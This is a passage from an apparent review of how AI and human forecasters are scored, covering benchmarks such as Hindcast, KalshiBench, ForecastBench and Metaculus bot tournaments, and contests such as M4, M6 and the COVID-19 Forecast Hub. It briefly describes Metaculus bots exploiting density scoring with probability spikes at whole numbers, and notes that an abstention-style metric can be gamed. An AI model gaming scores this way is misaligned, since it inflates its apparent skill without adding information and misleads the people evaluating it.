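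Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, tested nine models on 216 Polymarket questions that had already resolved. To stop the models from looking up the outcomes, they supplied an archive of Reddit posts that ended the day before each market closed, or on 31 January 2026 if that came sooner. Each model forecast from memory and then again after searching the archive. Here are five of the models, next to a constant forecast of the base rate:

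| Model | Accuracy, memory | Brier score, memory | Accuracy, archive | Brier score, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.5% | 0.214 | 71.1% | 0.184 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 0.250 | 60.0% | 0.230 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.6% | 0.234 | 72.8% | 0.179 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.1% | 0.375 | 56.5% | 0.292 |
| Ministral-8B | 52.9% | 0.281 | 56.8% | 0.242 |
| Constant forecast | 50.9% | 0.250 | 50.9% | 0.250 |

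When answering from memory, all nine models were more accurate than the constant forecast, but only three had better Brier scores. Llama-3.1-8B came second on accuracy but fourth on Brier score, where it only matched the constant forecast. Even with access to the archive, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and a small DeepSeek model still had worse Brier scores than the constant forecast.

Searching the archive made Llama-3.1-8B less accurate but improved its Brier score. The model switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, but its wrong forecasts moved closer to 50%. A wrong forecast made at 95% adds 0.90 to the total Brier score, while one made at 55% adds 0.30.

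*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. Each model answered yes or no and gave its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was yes. About 60% of the questions resolved to no, so always answering "no" would have been about 60% accurate, and always stating the base rate would have given a Brier score of 0.24.

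| Model | Accuracy | Brier score, published | Brier score, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.433 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | 0.22 |

Four of the models' Brier scores are probably wrong. By the published scores, only Claude beat the base rate, and GPT-5.2 did far worse than someone who always said 50%. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, yet 299 of its 300 recorded probabilities of "yes" were at least 50%. It seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer, so a confident "no" was scored as a confident "yes". The prompt may have caused this by also telling models that they should be correct 70% of the time when they were 70% confident. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen show the same pattern less strongly.

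The last column applies each confidence to the answer the model gave. Its scores are estimates from the published averages, but they change the result considerably. Claude and DeepSeek beat the base rate, Kimi roughly matches it, and GPT-5.2 and Qwen are slightly worse. DeepSeek has the lowest accuracy but the second-best Brier score by either calculation.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on a much larger set of 3,000 Polymarket questions, giving them only the question. On the half that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.210, not significantly better than the base rate, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, which was significantly worse.

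Three of the Claude models had training cut-offs after that period began, so they may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Opus 4.1, the exception, had the best score of all, so leaked answers probably don't explain Claude's lead over the base rate.

### Errors above a confidence cut-off

KalshiBench also reports how often each model was wrong when its confidence in an answer, yes or no, was above a cut-off. The recording problem hardly affects this measure, because it uses only the answer and how confident the model was.

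| Model | All answers | Above 70% | Above 80% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.7% | 27.1% | 23.1% | 20.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 32.9% | 25.9% | 29.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.3% | 32.3% | 32.6% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.7% | 30.3% | 28.3% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.7% | 24.7% | 23.6% | 14.7% |

A calibrated forecaster should be wrong less than 30% of the time on forecasts made with over 70% confidence, and less than 10% of the time on those made with over 90%. Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek meet this standard at the 70% cut-off, but no model meets it at 90%. An evaluator could therefore describe Kimi as reasonably calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on the cut-off.

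The models' ranking by error rate also changes with the confidence threshold. Kimi has the second-lowest error rate above 70% confidence and the second-highest above 90%. DeepSeek has the highest error rate overall but the lowest above both thresholds, so its confidence helps a reader decide which answers to trust. Qwen's error rate barely changes as its confidence rises, so its confidence is almost no help.

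Few answers meet the highest cut-off. DeepSeek's 14.7% error rate comes from 5 errors in 34 answers, and two more errors would have raised it to 21%. The measure is also easy to game, since a model that never gives a confidence above 90% can't make an error above that level.

### How the choice of questions changes a proper score

Even a proper score depends on which questions the benchmark asks. These are the results of always giving the more common answer, or always stating the base rate:

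| Questions | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket questions from which Hindcast took its sample | 83% | 0.14 |
| Li and colleagues, later half | 68% | 0.22 |
| KalshiBench | 60% | 0.24 |
| Hindcast | 51% | 0.25 |

Qwen3-32B had the best Brier score in Hindcast, 0.179, but a constant forecast would score better than that on the questions from which Ye and colleagues drew their sample.

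The test sample has nearly equal numbers of yes and no outcomes so that a model can't do well by always predicting no. But this balancing selects questions by their outcome. In the original pool, 17% of questions resolved to yes. A forecaster who gave every question a 17% chance would have a Brier score of 0.14 on the pool but about 0.35 on the balanced sample. The balanced sample therefore penalises a model whose forecasts reflect the fact that most Polymarket questions resolve to no.

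Ye and colleagues also kept only questions on which another language model judged Reddit's evidence to be strong. That model looked for posts supporting the outcome that occurred, so the sample probably favours questions where Reddit pointed to the right answer. This may exaggerate how much searching helps. Even so, searching made forecasts worse on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart. Nearly all resolved to no, but models treated fans' excitement as evidence for yes.

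A model's score also depends on the mix of topics. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.129 on weather and 0.208 on sport, so a larger share of weather questions alone could improve its overall score.

Comparing forecasters on questions that both answered removes most of these problems. Li and colleagues did this for Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, whose Brier scores were 0.183 and 0.192. The paired comparison showed that the newer model was significantly worse, by 0.009, even though the 95% intervals around the two scores overlap, because pairing reduces noise. The newer Sonnet was also slightly worse than the older one, but not significantly. The larger Qwen model was significantly better than the small one, by 0.024.

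### ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty

ForecastBench can't compare people and models on shared questions. It measures models against superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Models have been answering new questions ever since. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the comparison is therefore an extrapolation. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result.)

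Half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting platforms, such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half from data series, such as share prices. For the platform questions, called market questions, the main leaderboard adjusts each forecaster's Brier score by subtracting the Brier score of the platform's own forecast on the day forecasts are due. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.03 on easy questions where the market scores 0.02, and another scores 0.18 on hard questions where the market scores 0.20. The first has a lower Brier score, but their adjusted scores are +0.01 and −0.02, so the second ranks higher.

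*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, works through this calculation for August 2026. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions, where the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score was −0.017. The best AI system, from Cassi AI, had an adjusted score of −0.022.

The adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market doesn't depend on how hard the questions are. Dominus found that the average forecaster did better relative to the market when its price was close to 50%, so the mix of questions can still affect the adjusted score. But correcting for this changed the superforecasters' result by less than 0.001.

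ForecastBench then converts the adjusted score into a Brier Index. It adds back the market's average Brier score across all market questions, takes the square root, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. The index is easy to mistake for a hit rate. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds warn against this in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, using the example of a forecaster who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't. With a 50% cut-off, that forecaster is right every time but has an index of 51.

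Kučinskas and colleagues originally called the index strictly proper. After a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, conceded that it isn't. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which isn't a proper score. But the leaderboard takes the square root only after averaging, so its ranking is the same as by adjusted Brier score.

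An index can also change when the forecasts don't. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their adjusted score stayed almost the same. The average market question had become harder, which raised the amount that ForecastBench adds back.

### ForecastBench's latest standings

In early July 2026, the superforecasters ranked first across all questions, with an index of 69.3, according to the AI company Lightning Rod. Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On a preliminary leaderboard that uses only data-series questions, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters. By 11 August, Cassi's system had an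 index of 76.6 on market questions, one point above the superforecasters.

The Institute considers these results more consistent with equal skill than with an AI lead. Alexander (2026) goes slightly further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, citing them as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans. A direct comparison on the forecasting site Metaculus also showed little difference. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on the site's own scale, a gap that could easily be chance.

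ForecastBench's market questions mostly test whether a forecaster can improve on a price it has already seen. All forecasters, including the superforecasters, receive the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus calculated that copying this price would give an index of 70.9, and that three quarters of leaderboard entries score no higher. The Institute's own test models typically score 68.1 with the price. Without it they typically score 51.5, barely above the 50 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

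Dominus then tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the price in individual tests. This is reasonable evidence of skill, because others had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests.

The difficulty of these questions depends heavily on when forecasts are made. About half of the market questions are nearly settled, with a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%. Prices also become more accurate as news arrives. On 3,175 resolved questions, the Brier score of the market price fell from 0.084 ten days before the due date to 0.077 on the due date. The same forecaster will therefore tend to score better on a benchmark that collects forecasts just before markets close.

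Hindcast is a partial exception. When Ye and colleagues moved the cut-off from a quarter of the way through each market's life to the end, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose only from 61.0% to 63.4%, and its Brier score stayed near 0.21. Late information helps only if the forecaster can find and use it, and this small model's only source was Reddit.

### Declining to answer

Models can also raise their hit rate by skipping questions. Suppose a calibrated model faces 100 questions and gives its answer a probability of 95% on 40 of them, 80% on 30 and 60% on 30. If it answers them all, it will get 80 right on average. If it skips the 30 at 60%, its expected hit rate rises to 89%, but its expected number of correct answers falls to 62. If it answers only the 40 at 95%, it can be expected to get 38 right, a hit rate of 95%.

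To maximize its score, a model should always guess if the evaluator counts blanks as errors, but answer only the question it is most sure of if the evaluator ignores blanks. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the instructions state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

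A model whose answer has a chance p of being right can expect to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. The penalty is the same ratio that net benefit uses for false positives. In the example, the expected total scores are:

| Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered | Score, t = 50% | Score, t = 75% | Score, t = 90% |
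|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 80% | 60 | 20 | −100 |
| 70 | 89% | 54 | 38 | −10 |
| 40 | 95% | 36 | 32 | 20 |

The best policy depends on the confidence target, which the model knows before it answers. The rule works well for factual questions, where a wrong answer can be much worse than none. It provides less information about forecasts, because answers at 76% and 99% confidence count equally when the target is 75%. On yes-or-no questions, a model also has no reason to abstain when the target is 50% or less, since one of the two answers always has at least an even chance of being right.

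Most later forecasting benchmarks have continued to require probabilities instead. KalshiBench, which appeared a few months after the proposal, required a yes-or-no answer and a confidence level for every question, and Hindcast requires a probability for each. A model can then express ignorance with a forecast of 50%.

Benchmarks need a rule for blank answers. ForecastBench requires models to answer 95% of the questions and scores the rest as forecasts of 50%, so skipping an easy question hurts a model's score much more than copying the market price. Li and colleagues excluded unusable answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to only 1,152 of about 1,500 later questions, so its score of 0.189 covers a smaller set than the other models' scores. If the missing questions were harder than average, that score is too favourable.

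### Stakes as a sign of confidence

A model can also show its confidence by betting different amounts. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max to predict whether six other models would correctly answer 100 maths and logic questions. The three forecasters received each question and a short description of each of the six models, and after every 25 questions they learned which answers had been right.

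In half of the runs, the three models only predicted "correct" or "incorrect". In the other half, they also started with a million units of play money and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Each half contained 5,400 predictions. Accuracy was 79.1% without stakes and 81.5% with them, a difference that could be chance. But accuracy depended strongly on the size of the stake:

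| Stake | Predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The overall figure of 81.5% does not show the difference between predictions that were right about three times in four and a small group that was almost always right. Someone deciding which answers to check by hand could save a lot of work by checking those with small stakes first.

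However, these results don't show that the bettors could judge individual questions well. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38%. Always predicting success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been 86% accurate. Large stakes may therefore mostly show that the bettors knew which models were good at maths.

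The bettors' growing wealth also explains some of the pattern. They couldn't stake more in a round than they owned, and their average balance grew from 1 million to 4.3 million by the start of the last round. As they learned from the results, their accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over the same period. So large stakes were easier to place in later rounds, when predictions were more accurate anyway, although this can't explain an accuracy of 99%.

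A stake is also harder to interpret than a probability. The rules don't assign a probability to each stake, so 10,000 units could mean 75% confidence or 90%, and a cautious bettor will stake less than a bold one with the same belief. To recover a probability, an evaluator would have to learn from earlier bets how each model's stakes relate to its accuracy.

### How many questions a comparison needs

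Many of the differences between models on these benchmarks are between 0.01 and 0.03 on the Brier score. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculated how many questions it takes to detect a gap of that size between a forecaster and the market. If the forecaster says p, the market says b and x is the outcome (0 or 1), the gap on one question is

(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2x(b − p).

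Only x is random, so if the event has a true chance q, the variance of the gap is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². The gap is small and steady when the two forecasters nearly agree, and varies a lot from question to question when they disagree strongly.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assumed events with an even chance and forecasts 15 points from the market. For an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of questions is about 0.139 divided by the square of the average gap:

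| Average gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.03 | 155 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed. The number also depends on how far apart the forecasts are. If they typically differ by 10 points instead of 15, a gap of 0.01 needs about 620 questions. Related questions raise the number further, because forecasts on several contracts tied to the same election or inflation figure can all be wrong together.

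By this standard, several of the rankings are weak. With the Reddit archive, Qwen3-32B led Gemma-3-27B in Hindcast by 0.005 on 216 questions, but detecting a gap that small could take more than 5,000. Claude was the only model in KalshiBench to beat the base rate, and its published lead of 0.014 is about one standard error, so it may be due to luck. Li and colleagues used 1,500 later questions, which were enough to show a difference of 0.009 between two Claude models, but not one of 0.004.

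ForecastBench ranks a new model only after 50 days, because *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) found that reliable estimates of performance take roughly that long. The comparison with superforecasters remains imprecise however many questions the models answer, because the superforecasters answered only a small number. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions runs from −0.035 to −0.002, about seven times as wide as the gap between their score and that of Cassi's system. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

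## Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments are open to anyone, all entrants face the same questions, and the organisers announce the scoring rule beforehand. Entrants can therefore shape their forecasts to suit the rule, so the choice of rule is especially important. Organisers of the best-known tournaments have mostly ranked entries by proper scores and reported coverage or win counts separately, so readers can check how often the two kinds of measure agree.

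### Intervals in M4 and M5

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has run public forecasting competitions since 1982. The fourth, M4, took place in 2018 and covered 100,000 series of hourly to yearly data. Part of it tested 95% intervals, which the organisers judged by a mean scaled interval score, according to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M4 competition*. They also published the gap between each method's coverage and 95%.

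The scaled score is the interval score divided by the average seasonal change in the series, as *Convolutionally Low-Rank Models with Modified Quantile Regression for Interval Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains. For monthly data, this is the average change from the same month a year earlier. If that change is 10 units, an interval 40 units wide scores 40/10 = 4 when it contains the outcome. At the 95% level, the penalty is 40 for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval, so a miss of 5 units gives a score of (40 + 5 × 40)/10 = 24. The divisor comes from data that existed before the forecast, so the score stays proper.

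The coverage gap would have been a poor basis for choosing a winner. Coverage rates of 98% and 92% both give a gap of 3 points, although the second method misses four times as often. Errors on different kinds of data can also cancel out. Monthly series made up 48% of the total and yearly series 23%, so a method with 99% coverage on monthly data, 87% on yearly data and 95% on the rest would have had almost no gap.

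Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, produced the most precise intervals by combining a statistical model with machine learning. His method also gave the most accurate point forecasts, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and Their Far Reaching Contributions*. The organisers' own entry, a textbook method, came fourth on intervals. *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019) describes it as an exponential smoothing model, which gives recent data more weight, with normally distributed errors.

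M5, held in 2020, used Walmart's sales data and asked for several intervals around each forecast. Like M4, it judged only the forecasts. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) suggests that M5 could also have measured how much the forecasts would reduce a shop's costs from holding stock and running out of it.

### Coverage and scores for COVID-19 forecasts

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from research groups, companies and individuals. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks.

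Their main measure was the weighted interval score, which Bracher and colleagues had described for forecasts of this kind. Teams covered different weeks and states, so Cramer and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each model's forecasts and divided by the score of a simple baseline. The baseline predicted that deaths would stay at the latest week's level, with intervals based on earlier weekly changes. A relative score below 1 is better than the baseline. Here are nine of the models, in order of coverage:

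| Model | 95% interval coverage | Relative weighted interval score | Relative error of point forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 91% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 90% | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 88% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 3.17 | 2.74 |
| Karlen-pypm | 86% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| IHME-SEIR | 59% | 0.79 | 0.82 |
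| USC-SI_kJalpha | 52% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 1.37 | 1.21 |

If coverage had decided the ranking, the baseline would have come fourth out of 28 and epiforecasts-ensemble1 fifth. By weighted interval score, epiforecasts-ensemble1 came last by a wide margin. Its coverage was almost the same as the baseline's, so its intervals must have been much wider, its misses much larger, or both. Its point forecasts also had nearly three times the baseline's error, which suggests that some of its forecasts were very far off.

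The University of Southern California's model, USC-SI_kJalpha, had the opposite problem. It would have ranked 24th by coverage but tied for sixth by score. Its point forecasts were good, but if its errors were roughly normal, its 95% intervals were about a third as wide as they should have been. A reader could have used the model's past record to widen the intervals.

Coverage was somewhat informative about score. The three models with coverage below 35% all scored worse than the baseline, and the two best-scoring models were among the three with the best coverage. But across all 28 models, the rank correlation between coverage and score was only about 0.4.

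Coverage also didn't reflect how much harder it was to forecast further ahead. For most models, coverage hardly changed between one-week and four-week forecasts, while the baseline's average weighted interval score roughly doubled, from 35.8 to 70.1. The models' intervals got wider, which kept coverage steady but made the forecasts less informative.

The ensemble, which combined the forecasts from all eligible models, had the best overall score. It made the single best forecast less often than any other model, so a count of first places would have ranked it last. It won on average score because it was rarely far off, ranking in the top half more than 75% of the time. Some overconfident models, such as PSI-DRAFT, often finished in the top or bottom quarter, depending on how close the outcome fell to their forecast.

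### M6: probabilities and portfolios

M6 ran for twelve four-week rounds from March 2022 and tested decisions as well as forecasts. It covered 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. In each round, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the 100, from bottom to top.

The organisers scored these forecasts with the ranked probability score. If F₁ is the forecast probability of finishing in the bottom fifth, F₂ the probability of finishing in the bottom two fifths, and so on, the score is

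⅕ × sum of (Oⱼ − Fⱼ)² for j = 1 to 5,

where Oⱼ is 1 if the asset finished in group j or lower and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Like the CRPS, it adds up Brier scores for a series of thresholds.

Suppose a team gives an asset a 60% chance of finishing in the top fifth and a 10% chance of finishing in each of the other four. The team's score, where lower is better, is 0.06 if the asset finishes in the top fifth, 0.10 if it finishes in the second and 0.46 if it finishes in the bottom. A hit rate for top-fifth predictions would count the last two results as equally wrong. A benchmark that gave every asset a 20% chance of finishing in each fifth scored 0.16.

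In the second contest, teams chose how much of a notional portfolio to put into each asset, and they could bet on prices falling. The organisers divided each portfolio's return by the standard deviation of its daily returns, so a team couldn't rank higher simply by taking more risk. The investment benchmark held equal amounts of all 100 assets.

Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 (23%) beat the forecasting benchmark and 47 (29%) beat the investment benchmark. Eleven teams (6.7%) beat both, about the share expected if the two results were unrelated. Makridakis and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.04 between forecasting and investment scores among the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts.

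The introduction to their paper describes the 23% as a result for the top teams, but it comes from all 163. The introduction also gives an R² of 0.099 between the two ranks for the top teams, so one rank accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. In the detailed results, the correlation is 0.7 among the top 20% of teams in the overall ranking and 0.12 among the top 5%. These subgroup figures are weak evidence of how the two ranks are related, because the overall ranking averages them, and selecting teams by that average can create a relationship even if there was none.

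Luck probably had more influence on the investment results than on the forecasts. No team beat the investment benchmark in all twelve rounds, and one beat it in eleven. If 163 teams each had an independent, even chance of beating the benchmark in every round, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one doing so eleven or more times. But three teams beat the forecasting benchmark in all twelve rounds, and luck alone would be unlikely to produce even one such team. Their advantage was small, as no team improved on the forecasting benchmark by more than 2.5% over the year.

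### Could better forecasts have improved the portfolios?

Makridakis and colleagues conclude that most teams prepared their forecasts and portfolios separately. The top investors put no more money into assets they had forecast accurately than into others. Separate prizes for the two contests also let a team neglect one of them. Old entries may have further weakened the link between forecasts and portfolios, since the organisers reused a team's last submission when the team didn't send a new one. Only 26 of the 163 teams sent a new entry every round, and 39 sent just one all year.

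The teams' portfolios reflected their forecasts to some extent. The organisers worked out which forecasts would have made each portfolio the best choice, and compared them with the forecasts the team had submitted. The average correlation was 0.32.

To test whether good forecasts could have helped, the organisers built new portfolios from the submitted forecasts and their own model of risk. They then sorted the submissions into five groups by the correlation between forecast and actual returns:

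| Correlation of forecasts with returns | Return relative to risk, submitted portfolio | Return relative to risk, new portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | −1.4 | −3.2 |
| −0.08 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.08 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.22 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The new portfolios did better when the forecasts were good and worse when they were bad. This shows that a suitable method can turn accurate forecasts into better investments. It doesn't show that the teams should have adopted the method, because they couldn't know beforehand whether their forecasts would be good. The five figures average 0.3 for the submitted portfolios and 0.1 for the new ones.

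A comparison of the ten best forecasters over the whole year is more encouraging, because their record covers twelve rounds instead of one. The new method raised their average return relative to risk from 0.23 to 0.87, although the median rose only from 0.37 to 0.50. It lowered the average for the ten best investors from 2.05 to 0.65. Neither the investors' forecasts nor the views implied by their portfolios explained most of their success, and the organisers suspect that luck played a part.

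Combining forecasts improved accuracy in M6, as it had for COVID-19. The median team scored 0.162, slightly worse than the forecasting benchmark, but the average of all 138 teams' forecasts beat the benchmark. Individual teams tended to be overconfident. Even among the 38 that beat the benchmark, results they rated highly probable happened less often than forecast. Averaging makes such forecasts less extreme.

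### How Metaculus scores AI forecasters

Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, which are programs that use language models to answer its questions. It ranks them by peer score, which its *Scores FAQ* defines as 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's on the same question. Metaculus omits the minus sign from the logarithmic score, so higher is better.

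Suppose three bots give an event chances of 80%, 60% and 50%, and the event happens. Their peer scores are +37.9, −5.3 and −32.6. The scores on a question always add up to zero, so an easy question doesn't raise everyone's total. No bot can change the other bots' forecasts, so each maximises its expected peer score by reporting its actual estimate.

The prizes complicate this incentive, because each entrant's share is proportional to the square of their total score. An entrant certain to score 100 would have a squared score of 10,000, while one with an even chance of 0 or 200 would average 20,000, so gambling would raise the expected prize. Metaculus considers the system essentially proper when a tournament has many independent questions, because luck then affects the totals less.

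For numeric questions, a bot gives a probability distribution, and Metaculus takes the logarithm of its density at the outcome. On a scale where a flat distribution has a density of 1, a bot that spreads its forecast evenly over a tenth of the range has a density of about 10 there. If the outcome falls inside that tenth, the bot scores about 2.3 before the score is multiplied by 100. Metaculus adds a density of 0.01 everywhere to prevent infinite penalties, so the bot scores about −4.6 on the same scale if the outcome falls elsewhere. This score is the same whether the outcome is just outside that tenth or at the far end of the range, whereas the interval score and the CRPS would penalise the more distant outcome much more.

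Some bots have exploited this reliance on density. One question asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. The answer had to be a whole number, but Metaculus had set the question up as continuous, so a bot could put all its probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers. Squeezing the probability around each whole number into a tenth of the space makes the density there ten times as high and adds 2.3 to the score, even though the forecast contains no more information about deliveries. People entering their distributions on a screen couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus now converts such questions to a discrete format when it finds them. The spikes would have hardly improved a CRPS score, because they barely change the probability of a result below any given number.

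### Bots against professionals in 2026

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports on a tournament with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, held from January to April 2026. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions couldn't influence the choice. It then combined the forecasts within each group and compared the two groups.

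On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
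| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The gap nearly closed in a year. The spring confidence interval is also much narrower than the earlier ones despite a similar number of questions, probably because the bots' forecasts had moved closer to the professionals'.

The difference in average score between the professionals and the bots on the spring questions could easily be due to chance. Counting only wins would make the professionals look clearly better, because they outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, nearly three standard errors above an even split. Metaculus explains that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

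Suppose the professionals give each of 100 events an 80% chance, the bots give each a 76% chance, and 78 happen. The bots lose 5.1 points on each of the 78 and gain 18.2 on each of the other 22, so the average score is almost exactly zero. Both teams are equally far from the true frequency, but the professionals win 78% of the questions because they are slightly more confident about events that usually happen.

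The spring results don't prove that the teams were equally good either. With scores this variable, a one-sided test would need about 1,300 questions, or thirteen tournaments of this size, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points.

The professionals looked stronger in a ranking of individuals, where they took nine of the top ten places. But they had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and worked separately. Each professional's score therefore partly reflects the group's knowledge. The team comparison is fairer in this respect because it combines the bots' forecasts too.

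A rank also depends on who else enters and how many questions they answer. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of its own bots came 33rd in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public. This put it in the top 3% of 1,130 people, but in the lower half of the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, among whom it also ranked 33rd. Newer systems may do better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a bot from the company Preseen came third in a recent Cup, behind two people.

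Metaculus ranks bots in its tournaments by total peer score and gives zero for any question they skip. In spring 2026, one bot had an average score high enough for the top five but came 41st because it had answered only 51 questions. This rule discourages bots from answering only the questions they forecast best, but it also means a low rank can reflect a technical failure or a late start.

### Using a tournament to choose a forecaster

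Tournaments rank forecasters well on shared questions under known rules, but a user may need forecasts for only some of those questions. The COVID-19 ensemble beat the baseline in every state and territory, but its relative weighted interval score was 0.4 in New York and 0.9 in Vermont, so it improved on the baseline much less for Vermont's health department than for New York's.

The ensemble also did worse at some of the times when planners most needed it. In selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes, compared with 90% overall. The models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising. A hospital that prepared for the upper end of the interval could therefore have run short during a surge, despite using the forecaster with the best average score. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95% of outcomes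 during the selected waves, but they were so wide that planning around them would have been expensive.

M6 shows a similar gap between good forecasts and useful advice. The ten best forecasters' own portfolios had a median return of just 0.9%. To benefit from their skill, an investor would have needed both their probabilities and a sound way to turn those probabilities into investments.

The Forecast Hub archived the forecasts it received, so a health department can rescore them for its own state, time horizon and costs. The department should include quiet weeks as well as surges because, as Cramer and colleagues warn, judging models only at turning points may reward those that regularly predict extreme changes.

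## Trading tests of AI forecasters

A model can learn to forecast a market more accurately and earn less from it. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to label Bitcoin's next day as bullish, bearish or "consolidation" (little movement either way), using daily prices, trading volume and technical indicators. They trained it first on labelled historical data, then with a reward of 1 for each correct label and 0 for each wrong one.

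In *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the trained model labelled days more accurately than the untrained version, but its simulated trades had a lower total return. The most accurate version returned −14.8%.

Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which ignores how far the price moves. Suppose Bitcoin has a 60% chance of rising 1% tomorrow and a 40% chance of falling 3%. The label "bullish" then has an expected reward of 0.6, against 0.4 for "bearish". But a trader who buys will lose 0.6% on average (0.6 × 1% − 0.4 × 3%), while one who bets on a fall will gain 0.6%. On days like this, the reward trains the model to choose the label that loses money on average.

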